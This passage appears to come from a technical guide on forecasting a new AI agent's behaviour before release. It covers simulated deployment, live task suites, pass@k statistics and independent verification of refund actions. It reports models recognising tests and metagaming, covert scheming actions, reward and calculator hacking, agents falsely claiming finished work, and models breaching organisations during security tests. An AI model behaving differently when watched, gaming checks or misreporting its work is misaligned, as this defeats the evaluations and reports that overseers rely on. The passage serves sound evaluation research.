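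The simulation also doesn't directly measure what happens to customers. No customer reads B's simulated reply, so nobody learns whether it would have resolved the ticket. B could make fewer forbidden promises but also resolve fewer tickets, if its refusals are so confusing that people write in again. A single response also doesn't show how B's mistakes would build up over a long run.

### Whether a model can tell it is being tested

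A forecast also assumes that the candidate behaves in the simulation as it would with real users. A model that can distinguish a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave better during the test, which would make the result too optimistic. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that it may also behave worse if it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

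Even a large improvement can be hard to interpret if the model may have recognised the test. In 2025 OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions in its tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement might not carry over to real use.

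Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using responses from GPT-5.2. First, a separate copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as real traffic or a test. Second, a monitor searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for mentions that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Third, another monitor searched for metagaming. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines this as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the task. For example, a model that reasons about whether a hidden test will catch its shortcut is metagaming, even if it doesn't believe it is being evaluated.

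| GPT-5.2's responses in | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.89% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

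The classifier spotted the traditional tests easily. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly school assignments and users trying out the model.

These results favour the simulation, but they don't rule out that a model could tell it from real use. Two sets of conversations can have the same share labelled as tests and still differ in ways a model could learn to notice. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations it had started itself, whereas in a real forecast the candidate reads replies written by an older model, which may look unfamiliar.

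Li and colleagues found that such traces remain even after the last several messages are regenerated. They had six models from three companies judge how test-like one another's real conversations seemed, and the identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in those judgments. When they regenerated up to nine of the last messages with the judging model, the earlier writer's identity still explained 8% to 11% of the variation, however many they replaced. The effect may be smaller when the candidate and its predecessor come from the same family, as B and A might.

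Li and colleagues' broader benchmark suggests that models are getting better at telling tests from real use. Twelve models judged 746 transcripts of both kinds. Each model was scored by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies scored highest in its family. Question wording also affected the scores, and questions chosen for one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08.

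Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows whether it can tell, but not whether it considers the question unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures the two separately. It also distinguishes cues in the environment from cues in the task itself, and suggests that task cues may be unavoidable. A model has good reason to suspect a test when it is asked to do something that nobody would yet trust a model to do. Deployment simulation avoids most of these cues because it uses real requests, but for the same reason it can't test high-stakes tasks that nobody has yet given to a model.

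Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes the two, but not that they act on it.

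A model may work out more than it writes down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a part of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. During this part, the share of responses to alignment tests that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one test, metagaming then fell from 54.9% late in this part of training to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the model had stopped metagaming or had only stopped writing it down. The same doubt applies to the low rates of written awareness in simulated deployments.

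### Public conversations as a substitute

An outside auditor has no access to a company's recent traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered these by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their transcripts. With 100,000 of these conversations, forecasts for three GPT-5-series models were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

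*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a very rare one, but not to detect a doubling in the rate. Replaying WildChat conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in production, even though the conversations dated from 2023 and 2024 and an older model had written the earlier replies.

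Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. The ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to look for dangerous behaviour. They say they don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about high-stakes risks or because everyday faults, such as invented facts, drive both rankings.

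WildChat was least accurate where an agent's developers would need it most. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, including lying about tools and claiming that unfinished work was done, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

### Simulating the tools

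An agent's next response can involve many tool calls, whose results depend on files, databases and services outside the conversation. By the time a team runs the simulation, those have changed. Rebuilding them exactly may be impossible, and letting an untested candidate act on the live systems could cause the harm the team is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tool responses instead. They tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and a separate GPT-5.4 played the part of the tools. It could draw on four things:

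- the original run, so that it could return the recorded result for an identical call and a plausible variation for a similar one
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it could actually run many of the commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

The original run also helped the simulator reproduce failures such as a brief service outage. This matters because unexpected tool failures often trigger misbehaviour. But the original run becomes less useful as the candidate's actions diverge from those in it.

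To measure realism, the researchers showed another GPT-5.4 model the real and simulated versions of the same final turn in random order and asked which was real. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That is a large improvement, but it depends on the discriminator used. The researchers refined the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against this same discriminator, which they also strengthened during the process, and another model might detect differences that it missed. A response can also look realistic and be wrong. If a simulated payment system reports "refund issued" where the real one would have refused, a reader may notice nothing odd, but everything B does afterwards is based on a false result.

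Williams and colleagues therefore also compared misbehaviour rates. When they reran GPT-5.4 on its own Codex traffic, its simulated rates were close to its real ones, and OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the error bars. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories. The published comparison includes real rates only for GPT-5.4, so it does not yet test the method's forecasts for a new agent.

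### Giving a new model the old tool results

Reusing the recorded tool results takes less work than simulating them. Vispute and Kadam (2026) call this mock replay in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*. A new model or prompt reasons afresh over the tool results of an old run. The software then compares the old and new versions' conclusions at each step and checks whether they reached the same verdict. NovaFabric's similarly named "mocked replay" instead takes the model's responses from the record.

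Vispute and Kadam's example is an agent at Oracle that investigates technical faults. In one recorded case, it traced a failed database connection to a server that had run out of memory. A team could give the same evidence to a newer model and see whether it reaches the same diagnosis, without touching a live system. Vispute and Kadam plan to try this on 50 incidents with a different prompt. They have not yet reported results, so there is no evidence of how well mock replay predicts a new model's behaviour in service.

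The method suits tasks in which the agent mainly reads and interprets evidence, though even there, agreement with the old verdict is only a good sign if the old verdict was right. Replay works less well once the agent acts. For order 4190, the team could give B the recorded order details and see whether it requests a refund of $41.90 or repeats A's mistake and requests $4,190. If B gets the amount right, the recorded reply will still confirm a payment of $4,190, so the replay is no use after that point.

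## Live task evaluation: fresh runs on set tasks

A live task evaluation runs the agent on set tasks, with both the model and the tools responding. If B requests a refund of $41.90 for order 4190, the test payment system pays $41.90 and B carries on from there, so the team can see what B itself does through to the end of the ticket. But the team has to write the tasks, build a safe environment for the agent, and decide what counts as success.

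### Building a test for a refund

*τ-bench* (2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with tasks set in an online shop and an airline. A refund team that copied its design would work roughly like this:

1. Someone writes a task. A customer's lamp cost $41.90 and arrived broken, and the customer wants the money back. The task also states what the customer knows and will accept.
2. The software loads a copy of the order database in a fixed starting state and gives the agent the company's policy and tools.
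3. A second language model plays the customer and answers the agent's questions.
4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that should have resulted, which contains one refund of $41.90 and no other change.
5. The software restores the starting state and runs the next trial.

Comparing the whole database catches an extra refund as well as a missing one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists this clear definition of success as one of the benchmark's strengths. Anthropic also recommends scoring what an agent produced rather than the order of its tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that nobody planned for.

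Checking for a single correct end state works better for refunds than for shopping. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks agents, for example, to find a bag under $75 for a full day's backpacking. Several bags would do, so the researchers set the criteria in advance, about 7.6 per task, and let the agent choose the bag.

Restoring the starting state between trials matters because leftover changes can distort the results. If the first trial refunds order 4190 and nobody resets the database, a good agent will refuse to refund it again and fail every later trial. Leftovers can also give an agent an unfair advantage, as Anthropic found in some internal tests when Claude read the version history from earlier trials.

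The simulated customer is harder to get right. If it always supplies the order number, the test won't show how B handles a customer who refuses to look for it. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human users in these tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a direct check, in which real people take the customer's place in τ-bench while the agent and the scoring stay the same. A refund team could do this on a small scale with its own support staff.

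Other parts of the service are also hard to copy. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) says that developers still lack practical tools for controlling outside services and checking side effects in such tests.

### Which tasks to include

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for practitioners, separates benchmarks that compare general-purpose models from tests of a particular product. A model's score on a public benchmark can help a company choose a starting point, but the benchmark has no access to the company's order system. The refund team needs its own tasks.

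Anthropic divides live task evaluations into two suites. A capability suite contains tasks the agent struggles with, so it starts with a low pass rate and leaves room for improvement. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already handles, and its pass rate should stay close to 100%. As the agent improves, tasks can move from the capability suite to the regression suite.

Suppose a healthy agent passes each of 100 regression tasks 99% of the time. If the trials are independent, at least one task will fail in 63% of complete runs, so a rule that blocks a release after any single failure would block this agent most of the time. The team can rerun a failed task several times to find out whether its success rate has dropped, though a single wrong payment may be serious enough to investigate even if it doesn't recur.

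An agent can give inconsistent results on many tasks even when its overall score is steady. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the same coding agent, which used a mid-range model chosen to expose variation. The overall index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But of 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user, the agent passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

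For a first suite, Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that a small suite can detect. hamel.dev expects a mature set to grow to 100 examples or more. As with recorded incidents, the pass rate on such a set is not a forecast. At its illustrative resolution rates, B would score 44% on a suite with 80% disputed refunds but 53% on next month's evenly divided queue.

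The suite also needs tickets where the agent should refuse a refund. Without them, an agent that refunds everyone would get a perfect score. There is no accepted measure of whether such a suite covers enough cases. Huo and colleagues report that teams rely on their own judgment about edge cases and typical requests.

Test results can also be contaminated if the agent or its developers have already had access to the test material. A model that was trained on a public task may recall the answer. If B's model is newer than A's, it may have been trained on more of the tasks, and contamination then distorts the comparison as well as both scores. A model may also have been trained in the harness used for the test. To rule this out for one of their two harnesses, Bjarnason and colleagues wrote it themselves.

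Developers can also contaminate a test by adjusting the agent until it passes. Creadore revised his system after earlier attempts at one comparison, so he treats the final result as development evidence. The usual protection is to keep some tasks away from everyone who works on the agent and use them only when a version is finished.

### Sandboxes and real services

A sandbox is a closed copy of the services an agent uses. The team can reset it so that A and B meet the same conditions, but the real service may behave differently. *WebForge* (2026) describes this as a conflict between realism and reproducibility, and argues that no existing test of browser agents achieves both at a large scale.

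Huang and colleagues measured how quickly results from the real web go out of date. They scored one set of finished runs on all 77 tasks three times, each time checking the agent's claims against the current versions of the web pages it had cited. The mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Five immediate rescorings of another fixed set differed by less than one point, so the scoring model varies only a little, and nearly all of the decline must have come from changes to the pages.

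The researchers then ran three agents afresh on two occasions, 30 days apart, and scored each run promptly. Scores showed no systematic decline and the agents kept the same ranking, so delays in scoring distorted the scores more than the date of the run did. A one-month test of three agents can't establish that scores stay comparable for longer.

Some tasks become impossible over time. WebForge cites a check of the web benchmark Mind2Web in which 12% of the sampled tasks had expired within a year. Teams then repair their copies of a benchmark in different ways. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), one company excluded 55 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark as impossible, though many were only difficult, and another rewrote tasks in ways that made them easier. An agent that solved 500 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks would score 78%. If all 55 excluded tasks were among its failures, excluding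 them would raise its score to 85% without any improvement in the agent.

Some researchers try to limit the problem. *RMSWeb* (2026) uses the same procedure for every model to move expired booking dates into the future, and tests all models in the same period. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) commits its maintainers to periodically checking 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand, recording every change as a new version and archiving old versions. Neither method helps when a website blocks automated visitors, and *TimeWarp* (2026) expects such blocking to become more common.

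Sandboxes need version numbers as well. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses corrected versions of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores on the originals.

An evaluation connected to real services can also affect people outside it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). OpenAI's agents probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation the same month, and OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) in August. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident (2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

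A refund agent can do much less, but during a test it could still pay a stranger or email a real customer about an invented order. A team that connects a test to live services should therefore decide beforehand who may authorise the test, who will stop it and how much money the agent can move.

### Success once and success every time

An average score doesn't show how reliable an agent is on each task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another. Researchers describe such variation with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, which τ-bench introduced, is the chance that all k succeed.

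Suppose a team runs every task n times, and c of a given task's trials succeed. For any k up to n, the estimates are:

- pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. If an agent succeeds at a task in eight of ten trials, both trials succeed in 28 of the 45 possible pairs, and at least one succeeds in 44. Pass^2 is therefore 62% and pass@2 is 98%.

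Pass@k is useful if someone can try several times and keep the best result, as a programmer can with code. It overstates how reliable a refund agent is, because a correct second attempt does not recover money the first one sent to the wrong place. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents whose customers expect the same behaviour every time.

An agent with a 90% success rate has a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight trials of a task (0.9^8), if the trials are independent and the tasks are equally hard. If some tasks are harder than others, pass^8 is higher for the same average success rate. For example, an agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 58%.

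Real tasks vary widely in difficulty. In one harness, Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1% for Devstral-2. If every task had been equally hard, pass^5 would have been about 10%. Instead, the agent solved many tasks almost every time and failed others almost every time. The results of a weaker agent, DeepSWE-preview, varied more between runs, with a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

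Pass^8 measures how often an agent succeeds in all eight attempts at the same task, but a support manager may care more about eight different customers. If their tickets arrive at random and the outcomes are independent, an agent with an average success rate of 90% serves all eight correctly 43% of the time, even if some tickets are much harder than others.

### How small a difference a test can detect

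*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, each run once, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about ten percentage points for a score of 50% on 100 tasks.

Running each task *K* times reduces the uncertainty in the score. With *n* tasks, the variance of the score is (*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*, where *V* is the variation in success rates between tasks and *W* is the average variation between trials of one task. In Miller's example, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, running two trials per task instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and running four cuts it by half. Extra trials can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because they do not reduce *V*. The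 team needs more tasks to reduce the variance further.

It would also be wrong to count every trial as a separate piece of evidence. Three trials on an easy task will probably all succeed, so they contain less information than trials on three different tasks. A clustered standard error allows for this. It adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of results from the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × the sum of (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) over all pairs *i* ≠ *j* in the same group

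Here *n* is the number of individual results, *sᵢ* is one result, *s̄* is the average, and the sum includes each pair in both orders. When every task has the same number of trials, this is nearly equivalent to averaging each task's trials first and treating the averages as the data. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

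Results from small task suites remain uncertain even after errors are clustered by task. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each in every condition and made this correction, but it presents its intervals only as descriptions of those 15 tasks.

The team can estimate the difference between the versions more precisely by running both on the same tasks and analysing the difference on each task. If *r* is the correlation between the two versions' scores across tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B). Tasks that are hard for A are usually hard for B too, so *r* is usually positive, which reduces the standard error. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), pairing by task made several previously non-significant differences statistically significant.

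*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the example of 164 programming problems on which models score around 50%. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing, which compares the models problem by problem, lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

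Published advice on the number of runs can seem inconsistent. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, on their 500 tasks, nine runs per agent are typically enough for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement. *OpenGameEval* (2026) used 16 attempts at each of 84 tasks, but for the median pair of models, a difference had to be about nine points to have the same chance of being detected.

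Some of this gap comes from the smaller number of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues also count only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, while OpenGameEval allows for the chance that a different set of 84 tasks would have favoured another model. Nine runs may therefore be too few to support a claim about tasks beyond those 500.

It is worth checking the results on individual tasks before trusting any average. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run on a group of tasks, but by 0.300 on one of those tasks.

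### A tie in the Praxa pilot

Creadore tested whether a "reliability layer" improved an agent that works in a computer terminal. The layer added planning, self-checks, and the ability to undo a step and recover from failures. He ran each of 12 tasks three times with the layer and three times without it. The agent passed 17 of 36 trials (47%) in each condition.

Creadore describes the result as an observed tie and gives no interval. The intervals in this table do not come from his paper, but from arithmetic on its published counts:

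| How the calculation treats the trials | 95% interval on the difference in pass rate |
|---|---|
| All 72 trials independent | 0 ± 23 points |
| Clustered by task, arms not paired | 0 ± 36 points |
| Clustered by task, arms paired | 0 ± 14 to 16 points |

The first interval would be too narrow if the two arms had used unrelated tasks, because a task's three trials usually all passed or all failed. But the arms shared their tasks, so the paired interval is appropriate. It is much narrower because nine of the 12 tasks had the same number of passes in both arms. The layer raised one task from no passes to two and lowered two others by one pass each. With so few changes, the interval is only approximate, and the range from 14 to 16 reflects two common ways of calculating it.

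The data are compatible with a gain or a loss of ten points, so the tie does not show that the layer makes no difference. The increase in computation is clearer. The layer used 37% more input tokens and 51% more output tokens.

The pilot also had flaws that the intervals do not account for. All the trials without the layer ran first, so any change at the model's provider during the test would have affected the arms differently. The two arms used different settings for rebuilding the test environment. Creadore has planned, but not yet run, a larger comparison that would interleave the two arms and give each arm five attempts at each of 89 tasks.

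### What a difference in scores establishes

The refund team can run both versions on the same test task, as it can with a simulated conversation. If it runs A and B on every task, resets the sandbox each time and mixes the order of the trials, the difference in scores is causal evidence of how replacing A with B affects performance on those tasks. The team could instead assign each task to one version at random, but it would need more tasks for the same precision.

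The comparison is reliable only to the extent that everything else is held constant, including the harness and the budget of time and computation. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-6 Sol passed 38.96% of their tasks in the Codex harness and 32.47% in Qwen Code. But the model ran at high reasoning effort in Codex and at medium in Qwen Code. With both at medium, Codex passed 28.57%, three tasks fewer than Qwen Code. The settings may not be exactly equivalent in the two harnesses, but the reversal is a good reason to doubt that the harness caused the original lead.

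Effort also had a large effect within Codex. Raising it from the lowest setting to the highest increased the pass rate from 29.87% to 45.45%, at about five times the cost. If the refund team tested B at the highest setting but served customers at the lowest to save money, the test would not measure B as customers used it.

Rules about interrupted trials can cause a similar mismatch. Huang and colleagues reran any attempt that timed out or crashed until it finished. This is reasonable for comparing the quality of finished work, but a customer whose conversation with B crashes doesn't get a rerun. The refund team should therefore count interrupted trials as failures.

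Even with matching settings, B's higher score in the sandbox would not prove that B resolves more real tickets. B might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently once deployed. The simulation also ends before a customer could write in again a few days later.

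## Independent verification of what the agent did

B tells a customer that it has issued a refund of $41.90 for order 4190. The payment service acknowledged the request, but the company's ledger shows no payment. Someone who reads only the transcript will probably conclude that the refund went through. To find out whether the customer got the money, the team needs evidence that doesn't come from B.

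### From a request to a verified refund

Creadore separates the stages between an agent's request and its effect. Slightly simplified and applied to the refund, they are:

| State | What it means for order 4190 |
|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has asked for a refund of $41.90 |
| Dispatched | The harness has checked the request against its rules and sent it to the payment service |
| Verified | A separate look at the payment records shows one payment of $41.90 to the right customer |
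| Failed | The payment records establish that the refund did not go through |
| Uncertain | The request went out, and nobody has enough evidence to say what happened |

The acknowledgement shows only that the payment service received the request, which it might still reject later. The empty ledger doesn't prove that the refund failed, because entries can take time to appear. The team can conclude that it failed only after ruling out a late payment, for example because the service confirms that it cancelled the request.

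Timeouts are the hardest case. If the connection drops after the harness sends a refund request, the service may never have received it, or it may have paid the customer before the reply was lost. The harness may pay twice if it records a failure and tries again, or leave the customer without the money if it records a success. Creadore therefore keeps the refund in the uncertain state until the harness can read the outcome by a route that doesn't just repeat the agent's claim or the service's first reply. This check is called read-back, and it can also be inconclusive. To make retries safer, Praxa gives each action an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

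Test scoring needs an "unknown" verdict for the same reason. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) studied 192 runs on product-return tasks from τ-bench, 187 of which completed the return correctly. Gao then copied the records and removed the fields needed to judge the return. A checker with no rule for missing data marked all 192 copies as failed, while one that first checked whether the record was complete marked them all as unknown.

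Counting runs with unknown outcomes separately also gives a range that must contain the true success rate. When Gao hid the evidence for half of the 192 runs, 92 confirmed successes remained. The range ran from 47.9% (92 of 192), if every hidden run had failed, to 97.9% (188 of 192), if every hidden run had succeeded. The actual rate was 97.4%.

A verifier can also mistake a request for an effect. In one of Gao's tests, an agent tried to close a ticket under the wrong name. The test environment rejected the request, so nothing changed, and the agent then closed the ticket correctly. A verifier that counted requests would report a violation that never took effect. The attempt might still matter to a team that wants to know how often its safeguards are needed, and checking only the final state would miss it.

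### How independent a check can be

The most basic form of independence is checking the outcome separately. Creadore uses "independent" in this sense, so the same model may act and verify as long as the verdict rests on other evidence. A ledger lookup is independent of B's closing message only if the expected amount comes from the order. If the verifier takes the amount from B's request and B asked for $4,190, a ledger entry of $4,190 will look correct.

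A team can go further and have a fresh session of the model, or a different model, do the checking. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a framework for doing this with software that agents write, and reports a preregistered experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services from written specifications, along with its own tests, in five runs each. The researchers then measured how many of 46 deliberately introduced faults each set of tests detected.

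The builder's own tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average. Tests that the same model wrote in a fresh session, first without seeing the code and then with it, detected 95.4%. The fresh session did better on 11 faults, worse on one and the same on the other 34 (p = 0.006). But when GPT-5.5, a model from another company, acted as the verifier, its tests did no better than the builder's own. The experiment used only one pair of models, so it doesn't show whether using a different provider is unhelpful or this model was weaker at the task.

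Every program the builder wrote was correct, so Sion and April could measure how often a verifier would block a good release but not how often it would block a bad one. A rule that blocked release after any failed test would have blocked the correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Many of these failures occurred because the researchers' harness ran some tests without the inputs they needed. With the harness fixed, the rule would still have blocked eight, although only 0.7% of the verifier's tests were themselves wrong. One wrong test is enough to block a release under this rule, so someone has to examine the failures before acting on them.

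Independence also depends on who controls the verifier. IEEE Standard 1012, for software verification, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. In Sion and April's adaptation, the verifier should not share the builder's conversation, the builder's process should not be able to start, configure or stop it, and nobody should reward it for a pass. Using a different model as the verifier will not make the check independent if the team that built B can rerun the verifier with new instructions until B passes.

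An outside organisation usually has less to gain from a release than the developer does, but it may depend on the developer in other ways. The research organisation METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, with access to the model's raw reasoning. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about the results. METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

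### What different verifiers examine

| Verifier | What it examines | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic state check | Files or database records, against a rule fixed in advance | Passes faults that nobody wrote a check for, and fails valid results that nobody expected |
| Judge | Usually the transcript or some screenshots, against written criteria | Accepts a convincing account of work that did not happen |
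| Investigating verifier | The transcript, plus the files, databases and programs it chooses to inspect | Misreads the requirement, or treats the agent's own output as the correct answer |
| Human reviewer | Whatever the team supplies | Disagrees with other reviewers, and can't keep up with thousands of runs |

A state check should cover most of the verification for a refund, because the ledger and the order record the outcome. A judge or a person should assess whether B explained the policy clearly. Investigating verifiers are useful when the outcome can be checked but nobody has written the check.

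Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built one of these for finished runs. It gives separate sessions of a language model different jobs:

1. One session reads the run and lists the claims it contains.
2. Another derives the requirements for a correct result from the task statement and basic facts about the starting environment, without seeing the run. The agent therefore can't lower the standard by claiming, say, that passing the supplied tests is enough.
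3. A critic looks for a wrong result that would meet all the requirements, or a right one that would break them.
4. Further sessions propose a way to check each requirement, carry out the check in a copy of the final environment, and review the evidence.
5. Ordinary code combines the findings into a verdict, from "verified" down to "refuted". A check that crashes never counts as a pass.

The researchers tested this on 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, five for each of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. For each task, the verifier picked the best of the five runs, and the benchmark's tests determined whether the pick was right. The verifier picked correctly on 80 tasks, compared with 74 for a judge that used the same model but read only the transcripts. The strongest published result for a transcript judge, which used a different model, was about 78.

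The 80 is less impressive than it looks, because on 53 tasks the five runs either all passed or all failed, so the choice of run made no difference. On the other 36, the scores were 30, 24 and about 28. The scoring rule also gave credit whenever a passing run was among those tied for first. Verdicts on a short scale can tie more easily than fine-grained scores, which may explain some of the lead.

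The six mistakes on those 36 tasks show where such verifiers are weak. In two, the verifier approved a failed run because it had checked the agent's work against files the agent had produced. In two others, it rejected the only successful run because it read one clause of the task too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks.

The verifier also caught an error that the benchmark had missed. One task asked for a fast program to find the main eigenvector of a small matrix, and the vector had to satisfy a stated equation. The verifier found a matrix for which the agent's program returned a vector that did not satisfy the equation. The benchmark had passed the program because its correctness tests tried only one random matrix of each size, and its speed test did not check the answers. Certifying a run took tens of minutes, compared with about three minutes to produce it.

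### Evidence from the agent and evidence from the world

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for agents that operate phones and computers. The verifier labels each piece of evidence as asserted or attested. An agent's message that it has finished is asserted evidence, as is a screenshot from before the action. A file, a database record or a later screenshot is attested evidence. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it can't show that a requirement has been met. In the refund example, "refund issued" is asserted and the ledger entry is attested.

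Where it has access to the live machine, VeriCUA needs one lasting piece of attested evidence, such as a saved file, to confirm a requirement, and two separate checks to reject it. If it can't do either, it abstains. The researchers compared it with a judge that saw the final screenshot and with a script that a model wrote to check each task:

| Test environment | Failed runs the judge accepted | Failed runs the script accepted | Failed runs VeriCUA accepted | Runs VeriCUA decided | Its accuracy on those |
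|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the agents' false claims to have finished. In one case, an agent recorded three video clips when the task asked for one. The other two verifiers passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media records.

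The table counts an abstention as a rejection, which keeps the number of wrongly accepted runs low but also rejects some successful runs. On ScienceBoard, VeriCUA confirmed only 60% of the successful runs, while the script confirmed 72.5%. Access to stored data reduces abstentions. On AndroidWorld, a version that could inspect only the screen reached a verdict on 45% of runs. Adding access to files and databases raised this to 82%, and the number of wrongly accepted runs stayed at three out of 41.

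The figures also depend on the official labels, some of which are wrong. VeriCUA accepted 28 OSWorld runs that the official checker had marked as failures, and the researchers attribute about 18 of these disagreements to checker errors. The true rate of wrong acceptances is therefore probably well below 13.9%.

### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

Suppose the refund team uses a judge to score A and B. The judge's sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of correct runs that it passes. Its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of incorrect runs that it rejects. If an agent's true success rate is *p*, the judge passes this share of its runs:

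*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *Sp*) + (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × *p*

When the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the term (1 − *Sp*) is the same for each and cancels when we subtract A's rate from B's:

observed difference = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × true difference

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the measured gain is 0.85 times the true gain, so a true gain of 2.0 percentage points appears as 1.7. This makes the gain harder to detect, but its sign stays the same as long as the judge is better than chance.

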